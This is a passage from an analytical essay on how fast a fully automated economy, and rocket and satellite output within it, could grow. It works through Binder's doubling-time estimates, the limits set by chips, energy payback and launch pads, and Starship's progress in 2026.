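People would consume some of the output, and consuming half of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment would roughly halve the growth rate. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is consistent with a ten-month doubling time under full reinvestment, so it seems to leave out lags and depletion. With both included, Binder uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save and gets a growth rate of 0.32 per year at emergency hours, or a doubling time of 26 months.

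The share of production that people would reinvest is hard to predict, but Binder points out that competition would push it up. Suppose two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has more than twice the second's production after two years.

Rockets and satellites count as consumption in this calculation because they don't help build the next factory. Until space industry returns energy or materials, it competes with homes and cars for whatever the economy doesn't reinvest. If its share of output stays constant, it will double as fast as the whole economy.

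The slowing factors also combine. For an economy that runs on solar power with four-hour batteries, has Binder's average lag and consumes half its net output, the delay equation gives a growth rate of 0.21 per year, or 3.3 years per doubling, even with plants running day and night. The mass of payloads launched worldwide grew slightly faster than that between 2024 and 2025. That rate would still be very fast for a whole economy, but a forecaster who expects space hardware output to double every year has to assume more reinvestment, cheaper energy, or a rising share of output for space.

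### Computer chips

Many who doubt the one-year figure point to computer chips. Every robot and data centre needs them, and chip plants are slow to build and depend on specialised tools that few companies can make. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the ways AI could speed up its own progress and concludes that chip production probably has the longest lag. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) that the machines that print the most advanced chips would be the main limit by 2030, and might hold new AI computing to about 200 gigawatts a year.

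Binder answers that chips account for only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that industry can make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. The delay equation can test this reply. Suppose the economy would grow at 0.6 per year without any lag, and that a share c of its capital consists of chip plants and their tools, which take an extra three years to start work. Ignoring wear, the growth rate then satisfies

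λ (1 − c + c e^(3λ)) = 0.6

If c is 2%, growth falls to 0.55. Chip makers would have about five times as much capital committed as they would without the lag, but the amount would still be small. If c is 10%, growth falls to 0.46. So Binder's reply holds as long as chip plants are a few percent of all capital.

Under Patel's limit, one year's chips would draw 200 gigawatts, enough for nearly 17 million of Binder's 12-kilowatt servers. If each server replaced 130 workers, those chips would do the work of more than 2 billion people. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing as Carlsmith's median, they would do the work of about 22 million, and chips would limit the expansion almost from the start. The dispute is largely about how much computing it takes to replace a worker, which can't be determined from the input-output tables.

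Binder's answer also applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It doesn't address how fast chip production could expand from today's few suppliers, and a limit that disappears in the long run could still cause years of delay at the start.

### What averages can hide

Binder also admits to not having examined chips in detail and concedes that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector. An input-output table treats all products within a sector as interchangeable, so a shortage of one kind of bearing would not show up in a table that recorded only machinery in general.

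One way to check whether averaging hides bottlenecks is to repeat the calculation with coarser tables. When Binder merges the 398 sectors into 71 in Part 2 of the series, the central growth rate drops from 0.79 to 0.71, because merging lumps products that expansion needs with others that tie up more capital. If averaging were hiding bottlenecks, the coarser tables should give a higher rate.

The test is limited because the data on capital are less detailed than the data on purchases. Purchases are divided into 398 sectors but capital into only about 70, so the model gives each small sector the average for its group. A chip plant, for example, gets the same capital per dollar of output as electronics makers in general. If chip plants need much more than that, even the most detailed version of the model understates their weight.

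Average lags could also hide long delays in some sectors. Part 3 therefore gives each sector its own lag, based on the fastest construction times that industry has achieved, with extra time for chip plants and similar industries to begin normal production. Growth comes to 0.68 per year, close to the result with one lag for structures and one for equipment. This is some evidence that delays in chip production would not slow growth much, though the estimate assumes that AI removes all the time now spent on permits.

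### Other countries

American data might be unusually favourable, so Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 17 other rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. The average growth rate is 0.54 per year, the same as the American rate from 45-sector tables.

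The calculation leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer, because Binder could not find reliable Chinese data. He expects China's rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour. Methods that need many workers and little equipment have an advantage in this calculation, since robots can supply the labour cheaply. Developing countries might be faster for the same reason, but Binder found no tables for them with enough detail. The missing data probably matters less for estimating the doubling time than for predicting who reaches it first.

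### Economists' forecasts

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder mentions a widely cited estimate by a Nobel laureate that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade, and objects that it essentially assumes AI won't improve beyond its 2023 abilities. Binder thinks a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. That forecast may be right, but it is a judgement about technology that the economics of growth can't support.

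The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then copy themselves. Automating research too would speed this up, but without automated production it might not be enough.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, is sceptical because the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times as much, and because rich countries already struggle to keep growing at 3% a year. The point about resources largely fits Binder's figures for oil and copper. Thirty times today's output is about five doublings, and Binder agrees that oil would run short before the third. The paper and Binder differ over how easily industry could switch to other materials and energy. The historical evidence is weaker, because no past economy could manufacture its workers.

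### Possible and likely

The von Neumann rate is only an upper limit on growth with 2017 methods, so it doesn't show how likely such growth is. Binder argues that regulation would slow automation but that some government would eventually allow it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country or American state that refused it would watch its neighbours grow richer and stronger. The incentive is real, since at one doubling a year a two-year lead means four times the production. But this political argument has much less evidence behind it than the growth rates do. Governments have sometimes restricted profitable technologies for decades, and the countries most willing to allow full automation might lack the chips or machine tools to start.

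## How much faster copying could become

The one-year doubling time is for an economy where robots take over existing jobs and nothing else changes. Automated industry would probably grow faster than that. Ten doublings would take five years at six months each, and less than six months at 16 days each. Doubling every few months would need only methods that companies use now or used in the past. Doubling in weeks would need new equipment in every industry, and the case for doubling in days comes mostly from living things.

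### Doubling in months with known methods

In the later parts of the series on automated growth, Binder assumes industry can change its methods to suit cheap labour. An economy that reinvested everything could then grow at between 1 and 2 per year without any new technology, doubling every four to eight months. This compares with a starting rate of 0.68 per year for 2017 methods, including construction delays.

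The best-supported gain comes from dropping what exists only for human workers, such as canteens, payroll departments and head offices. Binder removes offices, shops and most services for managing staff, and takes 10% off the cost of vehicles with driver's cabs and industrial buildings with washrooms. This raises growth by 29%, to 0.88 per year. The 10% is a rough guess, but most of the saving comes from removing offices, which an automated firm clearly doesn't need.

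Running every plant as well as the best ones would add less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI could improve everywhere. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. Binder also assumes that half of the improvement would save only labour, which robots would already have made cheap.

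Shorter-lived equipment could help more. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while another does the same work for $80 but lasts 10. If r is the yearly return on other investments and L is the machine's life, its yearly cost is

price × r / (1 − e^(−rL))

At a 5% return, the durable machine costs $6.40 a year and the cheap one $10.20. At 70%, roughly the return in an economy that doubles every year, the durable machine costs $70 a year and the cheap one $56. Almost all of the durable machine's extra life then comes after the economy has grown so much that one old machine hardly matters.

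Some equipment can't become much lighter, because foundations still have to carry loads and power lines still have to carry current. Within such limits, Binder finds that cheaper equipment would raise growth from 0.68 to just under 0.85 per year, and that about half the gain would come from buildings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated these limits, and no measurements support them, so this gain is much less certain than the one from removing offices.

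Cheap labour would also favour methods that use more workers and fewer machines. In Binder's model, machine labour costs about 8% of present wages, roughly what the robots and data centres in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would cost to use. There, five cents' worth of data centre replaces a dollar of yearly wages, so if equipment has to earn 70% of its price each year, using the data centre costs 3.5 cents a year. Manual work also needs ten cents' worth of robot, which raises the cost to 10.5 cents, before wear and electricity. Faster growth would raise these costs, but it would also raise the cost of using every other machine.

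Given this choice, half the sectors in the model use less than half as much ordinary equipment per unit of output, and half use more than twice as many robots and computers. Economists have observed such switching only after small changes in wages, so applying their results to a 92% fall is speculative, as Binder acknowledges.

Older factories provide better evidence that production can work with more labour and less equipment. The American economy's potential growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies spent decades replacing workers with machines. That raised output per worker but required more equipment for each tonne of product. Binder's model can therefore use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that are similar enough to compare. It tends to use the oldest methods for heavy materials and 1987 methods for machinery. Each factory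 must use all of its period's methods, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also needs 1972-style construction.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Without offices, plus older methods for the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7 months |
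| Without offices, plus older methods for all 97 products, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The 1.12 rate is the most credible of the faster ones because it is based on goods such as metals and electricity, measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The rates in the last row also depend on machinery measured by its inflation-adjusted price, and a machine from 1987 may not do the same job as one from 2017. Forethought guesses that highly capable AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four just by running existing equipment better. Binder's overall gain is about twofold, and only part of it comes from better management.

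These rates still leave out consumption, and Binder has not recalculated the effect of depleted mines and oil fields for the new mix of methods. Energy is the larger problem, because the rates are based on the assumption that industry can keep burning fossil fuels.

### Energy payback as a limit on growth

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A panel that takes 60 megajoules to make and delivers 5 a day has a payback time of 12 days. If all the panels' output went into making new panels and energy were the only limit, the number of panels could grow by at most 1/12 per day, so it would take at least 8.3 days (0.693 × 12) to double.

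Binder extends the idea to every sector. For each one, Binder calculates how long the sector's equipment needs to produce that sector's contribution to an equal amount of new capacity, including what suppliers use. The table compares an economy using today's energy supply with one that runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms. Its figures include the savings from removing offices but exclude construction delays.

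| Sector | Payback with today's energy supply | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The whole economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 per year with today's energy supply, doubling in seven months, or 0.48 per year with solar electricity, doubling in 17 months. It grows more slowly than any single payback time would allow because each sector also has to supply the others.

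Energy also expands slowly during the transition from today's economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that machinery and metals double within months during this period, while utilities grow slowest. To double every few months without fossil fuels, an economy would therefore need a much cheaper way to collect sunlight.

### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

Most of the material in today's solar panels helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs a power grid to last one year. Its panels are plastic film, which robots unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. The film contains two thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well. Laboratory cells of this type turn up to 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for the film.

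A square metre of solar film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. After losses from dust, heat and other causes, the film delivers about 40 watts, so making enough film to supply one watt takes 0.10 megajoules. Cables and voltage converters add 0.05 megajoules per watt. One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system produces as much energy as it took to make in 1.7 days.

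Factories also need power at night and may be far from the best sunlight. Adding a 1,000-kilometre transmission line and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, raises the total to 0.90 megajoules per watt and the payback time to 10.4 days. Even if making every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, payback would take 3.4 days.

The plants that make all this take energy to build too. For each production step, let t be the payback time due to the energy the step uses directly, and b the time its plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. When an economy grows at rate λ, its equipment is on average 1/λ old. New plants have had little time to spread their construction energy over their output, so each step adds λ × t × b to the payback time. The total is

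T = T₀ + λS

where T₀ is the payback time without the plants and S is the sum of t × b over all steps. Aluminium smelting, the largest contributor, has t of 3.0 days and b of about 16 days, which adds 46 to S. For the whole grid, T₀ is 10.4 days and S is 154. Since λ cannot exceed 1/T, the fastest possible growth satisfies

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the plants raises the doubling time to 16 days.

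| Grid design | Payback time without plants | Doubling time with plants and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

These times assume that the factories are next to each other. If materials waited up to 12 days between steps, the doubling time would still be about ten days to a month.

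Binder used Claude to estimate the weight of the 36 kinds of plant involved. Most of the estimates are lower than the weight of today's plants, some by a factor of six. If the plants needed as much equipment as today's factories use, the 13-day figure would rise to 32 days, so optimistic plant designs explain only part of the speed.

Nobody has run such a grid, and some parts may not last a year. If the film failed after 90 days, only 2% of all the film ever made would have stopped working, because the total would double every 16 days. The batteries are riskier, because one of their catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. If it failed after 500 hours, about two-fifths of all the batteries ever made would no longer work. A simpler catalyst would avoid this but lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

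Growth this fast would soon run into limits on materials and land. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the film contains, would run short at around 100 terawatts, although seawater holds far more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Covering all the land on Earth with film would provide about 6,000 terawatts. Reaching that from today's roughly 18 terawatts would take 8.4 doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each.

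### Robots, vehicles and chips

The solar calculation puts an upper limit on how fast energy production could grow, but it is little guide to the rest of industry. It counts the energy in the trucks and machines that install the grid, but leaves out the long supply chains needed to build them and the production of robots and computer chips. Binder accepts that production of complex machinery might grow more slowly than the grid, and finds it harder to analyse from physical principles.

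Binder's payback times suggest that the rest of industry would double more slowly than the grid, which takes 16 days. Today's machine tools have a payback time of 29 days, so they can't double in less than 20 days. If energy were free but industry otherwise kept its present methods, the economy would grow at about 1.5 per year and double every five and a half months. For the whole economy to double in 16 days, engineers would have to redesign most other equipment as radically as the solar panels.

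Long production times would be a particular problem. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory. In an economy that doubled every 16 days, chip makers would have to start 49 chips for every one they finished, because demand would have grown that much by the time the new chips were ready. If AI cut the production time to 30 days, as Binder assumes, the ratio would fall to 3.7. That looks manageable for chips alone, but robots and vehicles contain many other parts, each with its own delays.

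Doubling in weeks is therefore plausible for energy equipment but unproven for a whole economy.

### What living things show

Some bacteria and algae double in hours. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought chose flies and rats for comparison because they have brains and can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways, which a machine that built varied products would also need to do. Forethought therefore treats days or weeks as the likely limit for robots.

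The comparison is partly a check on experience curves, which don't provide a sensible limit on how fast robots could double. By the time robots had filled the Earth, their doubling time would be a few days in Forethought's slow case, a few hours in its middle case and less than a second in its fast case.

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram. If flies doubled every three days, one fly's descendants would weigh 4 tonnes, as much as an empty Falcon 9 upper stage, after 32 doublings, or a little over three months. A self-copying machine could therefore build up the mass of a rocket quickly. But the flies' doubling time doesn't include the time plants and yeast took to make their food, which flies turn into more flies at room temperature. Rocket builders have to start with ore, purify and melt it, and make tanks, valves and chips that look nothing like the machines producing them.

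Forethought suggests that small machines could copy themselves first and then switch to building more complex ones. If they multiplied for three months and then needed a year to make tools, factories and rockets, the first rocket would take 15 months, most of it spent on steps that flies never perform. Rocket output could later double every three days, but only if the tools and factories could multiply that fast too, and the fly provides no evidence that they could.

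A reader of Forethought's note cited duckweed, a small floating plant, as evidence that future technology could outpace today's solar panels. Duckweed is a better example than the fly in one respect, because it grows on sunlight and simple nutrients. But Binder's objection to algae also applies to duckweed, because such organisms cannot generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances. Binder adds that if even nanotechnology had to store power overnight and send it across a country, it would need batteries and wires and would still take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, energy alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

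### Smaller machines

An engineer who read Binder's series proposed speeding up growth by shrinking the whole factory. A cutting tool that moves at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in a fifth of the time. Many processes speed up this way, though the engineer named ovens and electric motors among the exceptions. The engineer estimated that machines a fifth of normal size, combined with longer working hours and short-lived equipment, would cut a machine shop's doubling time from a year to about five weeks.

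Small machines make small products, but they could also build larger machines. A machine's mass scales with the cube of its length, so a machine at one-fifth scale weighs 1/125 as much as the original. One small machine would need seven doublings, or about eight months, to produce a population with the mass of a single full-sized machine. After that, the small machines would far outgrow full-sized ones that doubled once a year.

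The estimate is informal, and the difficulty is precision. A part one-fifth the size needs tolerances five times finer to fit as well, and chips already have features far too small for ordinary tools to make.

Shrinking machines doesn't reduce the energy needed to refine a kilogram of metal, either. Machines that process their own weight five times as fast need five times as much power per kilogram of machine. If they relied on ordinary solar farms with a payback time of 1.6 years, their power supply would take at least 13 months to double, however fast the machines could copy themselves. To double faster than that, miniature factories would also need something like Binder's film.

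### Which limits also apply in space

The time collectors take to recover the energy used to make them limits growth anywhere, but sunlight is easier to collect in space. Near the Earth, it delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. Many orbits have little or no night, so collectors there need few batteries, and factories beside them need no long transmission lines. If Binder's film worked equally well in orbit, it would take about four hours to collect the energy used to make it.

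However, the film might be hard to make there. About two-thirds of its mass is plastic, which requires carbon and hydrogen, and both are scarce on the Moon. Rock in space contains plenty of silicon, iron and aluminium, but metals such as copper might take much more energy to extract where water and geological activity have not concentrated them into ores. Factories could make the film on Earth, but each kilogram takes 41 megajoules to make and at least another 30 to put in orbit, and real rockets use several times that minimum.

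Heat is a more serious limit, because factories in space have no air or water to carry it away. A radiator at 27°C can give off at most 460 watts per square metre from each side. Making one with 5 kilograms of aluminium per square metre would take 380 megajoules per square metre, or 0.41 megajoules for each watt removed by both sides together. That adds almost five days to the energy payback time, nearly thirty times as much as the film. Furnaces can use smaller radiators because hotter surfaces radiate much faster, but chips and motors have to stay cool.

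Machine tools and chip production would slow growth in space as they would on Earth, and shipping delays would slow it further. If industry doubled every 16 days and parts took three months to arrive, suppliers would have to send about 49 parts each day for every one that arrived that day. An industry in space could double that fast only if it made nearly all of its parts close by.

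## Rocket and satellite output in the first years after automation

Rockets and satellites are such a small part of world industry that their output could grow much faster than the economy for years if their makers took a larger share of its metal, machine tools and robots. But an automated economy grows slowly at first, and new rocket factories and launch pads take time to build.

### What a rising share adds

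Space hardware output grows at the economy's rate plus the growth rate of its share of world output. Similarly, the number of times it doubles is the number of times the economy doubles plus the number of times that share doubles. SpaceNexus, an industry website, gives rough 2025 revenues of $19 billion for satellite manufacturing and $9 billion for launches, which together were 0.024% of world output of about $117 trillion. If that share rose a hundredfold, to 2.4%, space hardware output would double log₂ 100, or about 6.6, more times than the economy.

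Space hardware's starting share of the economy is uncertain. The Space Foundation's *Global Space Economy Report* (2026) says commercial satellite manufacturing revenue rose 67% in 2025 and commercial launch revenue 49%, while SpaceNexus lists growth of only 12% and 15%. If the SpaceNexus revenues predate the larger rise, the present share is closer to 0.04%, and space hardware would need 0.7 fewer doublings to reach any given share of the economy.

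A share of 2.4% would be very large for one product, since machinery of all kinds makes up only 1.1% of American output. Chips are a more modest comparison, with sales of about $620 billion in 2024 according to the OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026*. Rocket and satellite output would double an extra 4.5 times if it grew to that size.

Growth in space hardware would strain specialised suppliers long before it strained the whole economy. New Space Economy cites official estimates that space manufacturing, including ground equipment, made up 6.4% of the value added by American makers of computers and electronics in 2022, and 7.5% of that added by makers of transport equipment other than cars. After about four doublings, space manufacturing would need as much output as these industries now produce in total, so they too would have to grow faster than the economy.

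Space hardware output grows faster than the economy only while its share of the economy's output is rising. If that share rose a hundredfold over ten years, it would add 0.46 per year to the growth rate of space hardware output. Binder estimates that the economy would grow at 0.32 per year after allowing for consumption. Space hardware output would then double every 11 months while its share was rising and every 26 months afterwards.

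### The slow first doubling

Part 2 of Binder's series on automated growth covers the switch from today's economy. It begins with a simple case in which investors put a fixed fraction f of present output Y into automated factories, which then reinvest everything they make. If K is the factories' capital and λ their growth rate, then

dK/dt = λK + fY

K(t) = (fY / λ) × (e^(λt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when these factories produce as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs κ dollars of capital, that happens at

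t = (1 / λ) × ln(1 + λκ / f)

Americans now put about 13% of GDP into physical capital, and investing all of that in automated factories would double the economy in about five years. If they invested only 0.1% of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the fraction of GDP invested.

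Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 sectors and allocates new equipment among them while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. Energy output, again used as a proxy for the size of the economy, grows slowly because the energy industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. The table shows how long it takes to double if plants run around the clock.

| Share of output reinvested | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
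|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder thinks four to five years is most likely. Consuming half the output roughly halves growth in the long run, but it adds only a couple of months here because machine makers are so small at first that they can't use much more investment. Construction delays matter far more than consumption in these first years. Tearing down houses and shops to reuse their materials would save a few months at best.

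The second doubling is quicker, taking 2.3 years with half of output reinvested and a half-year delay. The model starts with mature automation, so actual growth could be slower if investors hesitate or robot builders need practice. But output could double sooner if companies had already begun building more machinery before AGI arrived.

Suppose the economy follows this path for its first two doublings, which take 6.6 years, and then doubles every two years. After ten years it will have doubled 3.7 times and be 13 times as large. The next table combines this growth with different increases in the share of the economy that goes to space hardware.

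| Share of world output in year ten | Doublings from the rising share | Total doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024%, as now | 0 | 3.7 | 2.7 years |
| 0.24% | 3.3 | 7.0 | 1.4 years |
| 0.53%, about the size of the chip industry | 4.5 | 8.2 | 1.2 years |
| 2.4% | 6.6 | 10.3 | 1.0 year |

If its share stayed the same, space hardware output would grow only slightly faster than the mass launched to orbit did from 2024 to 2025. Most of the growth in the last row comes from the rising share, which would require customers to spend about $37 trillion a year by year ten at today's prices, nearly a third of present world output. Demand for communications satellites could not account for that much spending, so the faster rows depend on some new use, such as computing in orbit.

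### How sudden demand has raised output

Past surges in demand give some idea of how quickly an industry can expand. Denain and Rivière, of the research institute Epoch AI, collected such cases to estimate how fast robot production could grow. They started with current output and its recent trend.

| Robot type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
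| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids. Companies buy four-legged robots for inspection and security work, while most humanoids go to research and marketing. Robotic arms are an example of how slowly a useful but mature product can grow when nothing raises demand.

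They then compared the yearly growth factor, meaning one year's output divided by the previous year's, before and after a surge in demand.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
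| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière put the range for the most comparable cases at 1.4 to 2.2, excluding rubber at one end and drones at the other. They estimate that a similar surge would shorten the doubling time to 5–8 months for four-legged robots and 10–16 months for mature types.

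The same method works for space. The mass launched to orbit grew by a factor of 1.26 in 2025, a rate at which it doubles every three years. Multiplying that annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 would cut the doubling time to between 8 and 15 months.

A surge of this size adds 0.34 to 0.79 per year to the growth rate. If that extra growth all came from a rising share of the economy, the share would take 6 to 14 years to rise a hundredfold. Four years of such growth, roughly as long as American mobilisation lasted, would bring only 2 to 4.6 doublings. A hundredfold rise within a decade would therefore require wartime growth to continue for longer than it did in the wars. Robots might make that possible, since wartime factories had to find and train people, but these cases don't show that they would.

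### Factories, parts and launch pads

Output can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Space hardware is mostly made in countries where factories take longer to build. American firms built 83% of the commercially procured satellites launched in 2025, according to the Satellite Industry Association.

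Specialised parts can also hold back production. A humanoid robot needs precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world now makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

Two estimates of humanoid output at the end of 2030 assume that demand surges at the end of 2027. Applying the historical growth factors gives 10 to 30 million robots a year, while counting factories and reducers gives a plausible range of 5 to 10 million. Shortages of factories and reducers therefore reduce growth by one to 1.6 doublings, a delay of about six to eight months at those growth rates. Both estimates also assume that people run the factories and leave out robots that build robots, so an automated industry could catch up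 faster after the first few waves. Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots in use by about the fourth year, which is broadly consistent with these figures.

Rocket builders also need special equipment, such as engine test stands and the tools that form and weld large tanks. No comparable study shows how long it would take to build enough of this equipment, but the humanoid example suggests a delay of less than a year, after which growth would continue.

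Launch pads are harder to multiply because they need government permission and empty land, usually on a coast. A single accident can also destroy a pad. Blue Origin lost its only pad for the New Glenn rocket in 2026. David T, a reader of Forethought's report on orbital data centres, wrote that the industry expected this to set the company back a full year.

Forethought notes that Federal Aviation Administration approvals limit Starship to 145 launches a year. At 150 tonnes each, those flights could carry about 22,000 tonnes, nearly seven times the mass launched worldwide in 2025. Annual launch mass could therefore double 2.8 times before SpaceX needed a higher limit. Forethought estimates that data centres in orbit would need at least 35 times as many launches to become a substantial part of the world's computing. Two presidential orders in 2025 directed American agencies to speed up or drop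 environmental reviews of launches, but a later government could reverse them.

Fuel would not limit launches at first. A Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant per launch, roughly a fifth of it methane. Ten thousand launches a year would use about 10 million tonnes of methane, well under 1% of the world's natural gas production. A million would use about a third of that production.

### Two paths for Starship

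Forethought's report includes a slow and a fast scenario for data centres in orbit. Both describe what people might achieve if AI does not transform the economy. Forethought intended them as rough 10th and 90th percentile cases.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Starship becomes rapidly reusable | Mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Factories | 3 | 4 |
| Starships built | 18 by 2031 | At least 48 by early 2028 |
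| Time between flights of one Starship | 6 days | 1 day |
| Launches | 1,095 in 2031 | More than 10,000 in 2028 |
| Computing power in orbit | About 4 gigawatts in 2031 | Up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

Even the slow scenario is ambitious. If every flight carried 150 tonnes, its 1,095 launches would carry 164,000 tonnes, or 51 times the mass launched worldwide in 2025. To reach that, launched mass would have to double every 13 months for six years, compared with every 21 months in the early space age. The fast scenario requires a doubling every four months for three years.

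Neither scenario needs many Starships, because each one flies often. At one flight a day, 10,000 launches a year would take 27 Starships. At one flight every six days, they would take 164. The extra 137 would cost $12 billion at Forethought's estimate of $90 million each. A rich automated economy could easily afford that, so slow turnaround need not limit the number of launches.

How many flights each vehicle lasts matters more. If Starships lasted 25 flights, SpaceX would have to build 400 a year to sustain 10,000 launches a year, slightly more than its eventual goal of building about one a day. If they lasted ten flights, it would have to build 1,000 a year. Reuse also determines most of the cost of a launch, as Forethought's estimates show.

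| Reuse | Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per launch | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| Booster only | 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| Both stages | 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| Both stages | 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| Both stages | 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

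The cost per launch is the cost of building each stage divided by the number of times it flies, plus the cost of operations. Forethought's figures imply that a booster costs $60 million to build and an upper stage $30 million. Operations cost $5 million per flight at first and $2 million in the last row.

Cheap machine labour would reduce launch costs most while SpaceX still had to replace vehicles often. If automation cut building costs by 46%, as in the earlier satellite example, the launch cost per kilogram would fall from $475 to $268 without reuse, and from $93 to $66 with ten flights per stage. With 100 flights per stage, it would fall only from $19 to $17, because fuel and ground operations would still cost about $13 per kilogram.

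### Starship at the end of 2026

Starship had flown 11 times when Forethought wrote its report, and its upper stage had never returned to the launch site. SpaceX has since made quick progress.

A new version of Starship first flew on 22 May 2026, but several booster engines failed on the way back (Spaceflight Now, *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch*, 2026). On Flight 13, in July, the booster reached its target off Texas but hit the water hard (Spaceflight Now, *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight*, 2026). Starship first reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 of the new Starlink V3 satellites (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026).

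Flight 15 carried another 26. It ended on 14 November, when the launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the tower. SpaceX had caught three boosters of an older version and flown two of them again (David, *Starship Flight 15*, 2026). It has yet to recover both stages from one flight or reuse an upper stage. The earliest date for Flight 16 is 16 December (林, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*, 2026).

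Starship has therefore met the fast scenario's first condition, which was to begin deploying V3 satellites in 2026. Its launch rate, however, is far behind. If Flight 16 launches on time, Starship will have flown five times in 2026. Reaching even the slow scenario's 1,095 launches in 2031 would take 7.8 doublings in five years, or one every eight months. By comparison, Falcon flights doubled every 1.8 years between 2020 and 2025.

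Musk's own target is higher still, at about 10,000 launches a year, which he thinks 20 to 30 Starships could provide (Fortune, 2026). Each would have to fly 333 to 500 times a year. On Flight 15 the upper stage took 22.5 hours to return, so a vehicle on the same flight plan could make at most 389 trips a year, even with no time on the ground. Shorter flights would raise that limit, but Musk's plan leaves little time for inspection or bad weather.

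Readers of Forethought's work have raised similar doubts. David T thought the figure of 10,000 launches by 2028 allowed for no development setbacks, capacity limits or weather delays. He argued that SpaceX's launch rate was already exceptional, which made another fiftyfold increase in two years with an experimental rocket harder to believe. A commenter on Forethought's podcast about the report saw less than a 5% chance that launch costs would fall to $100 per kilogram, or that Starship would fly daily, by 2032.

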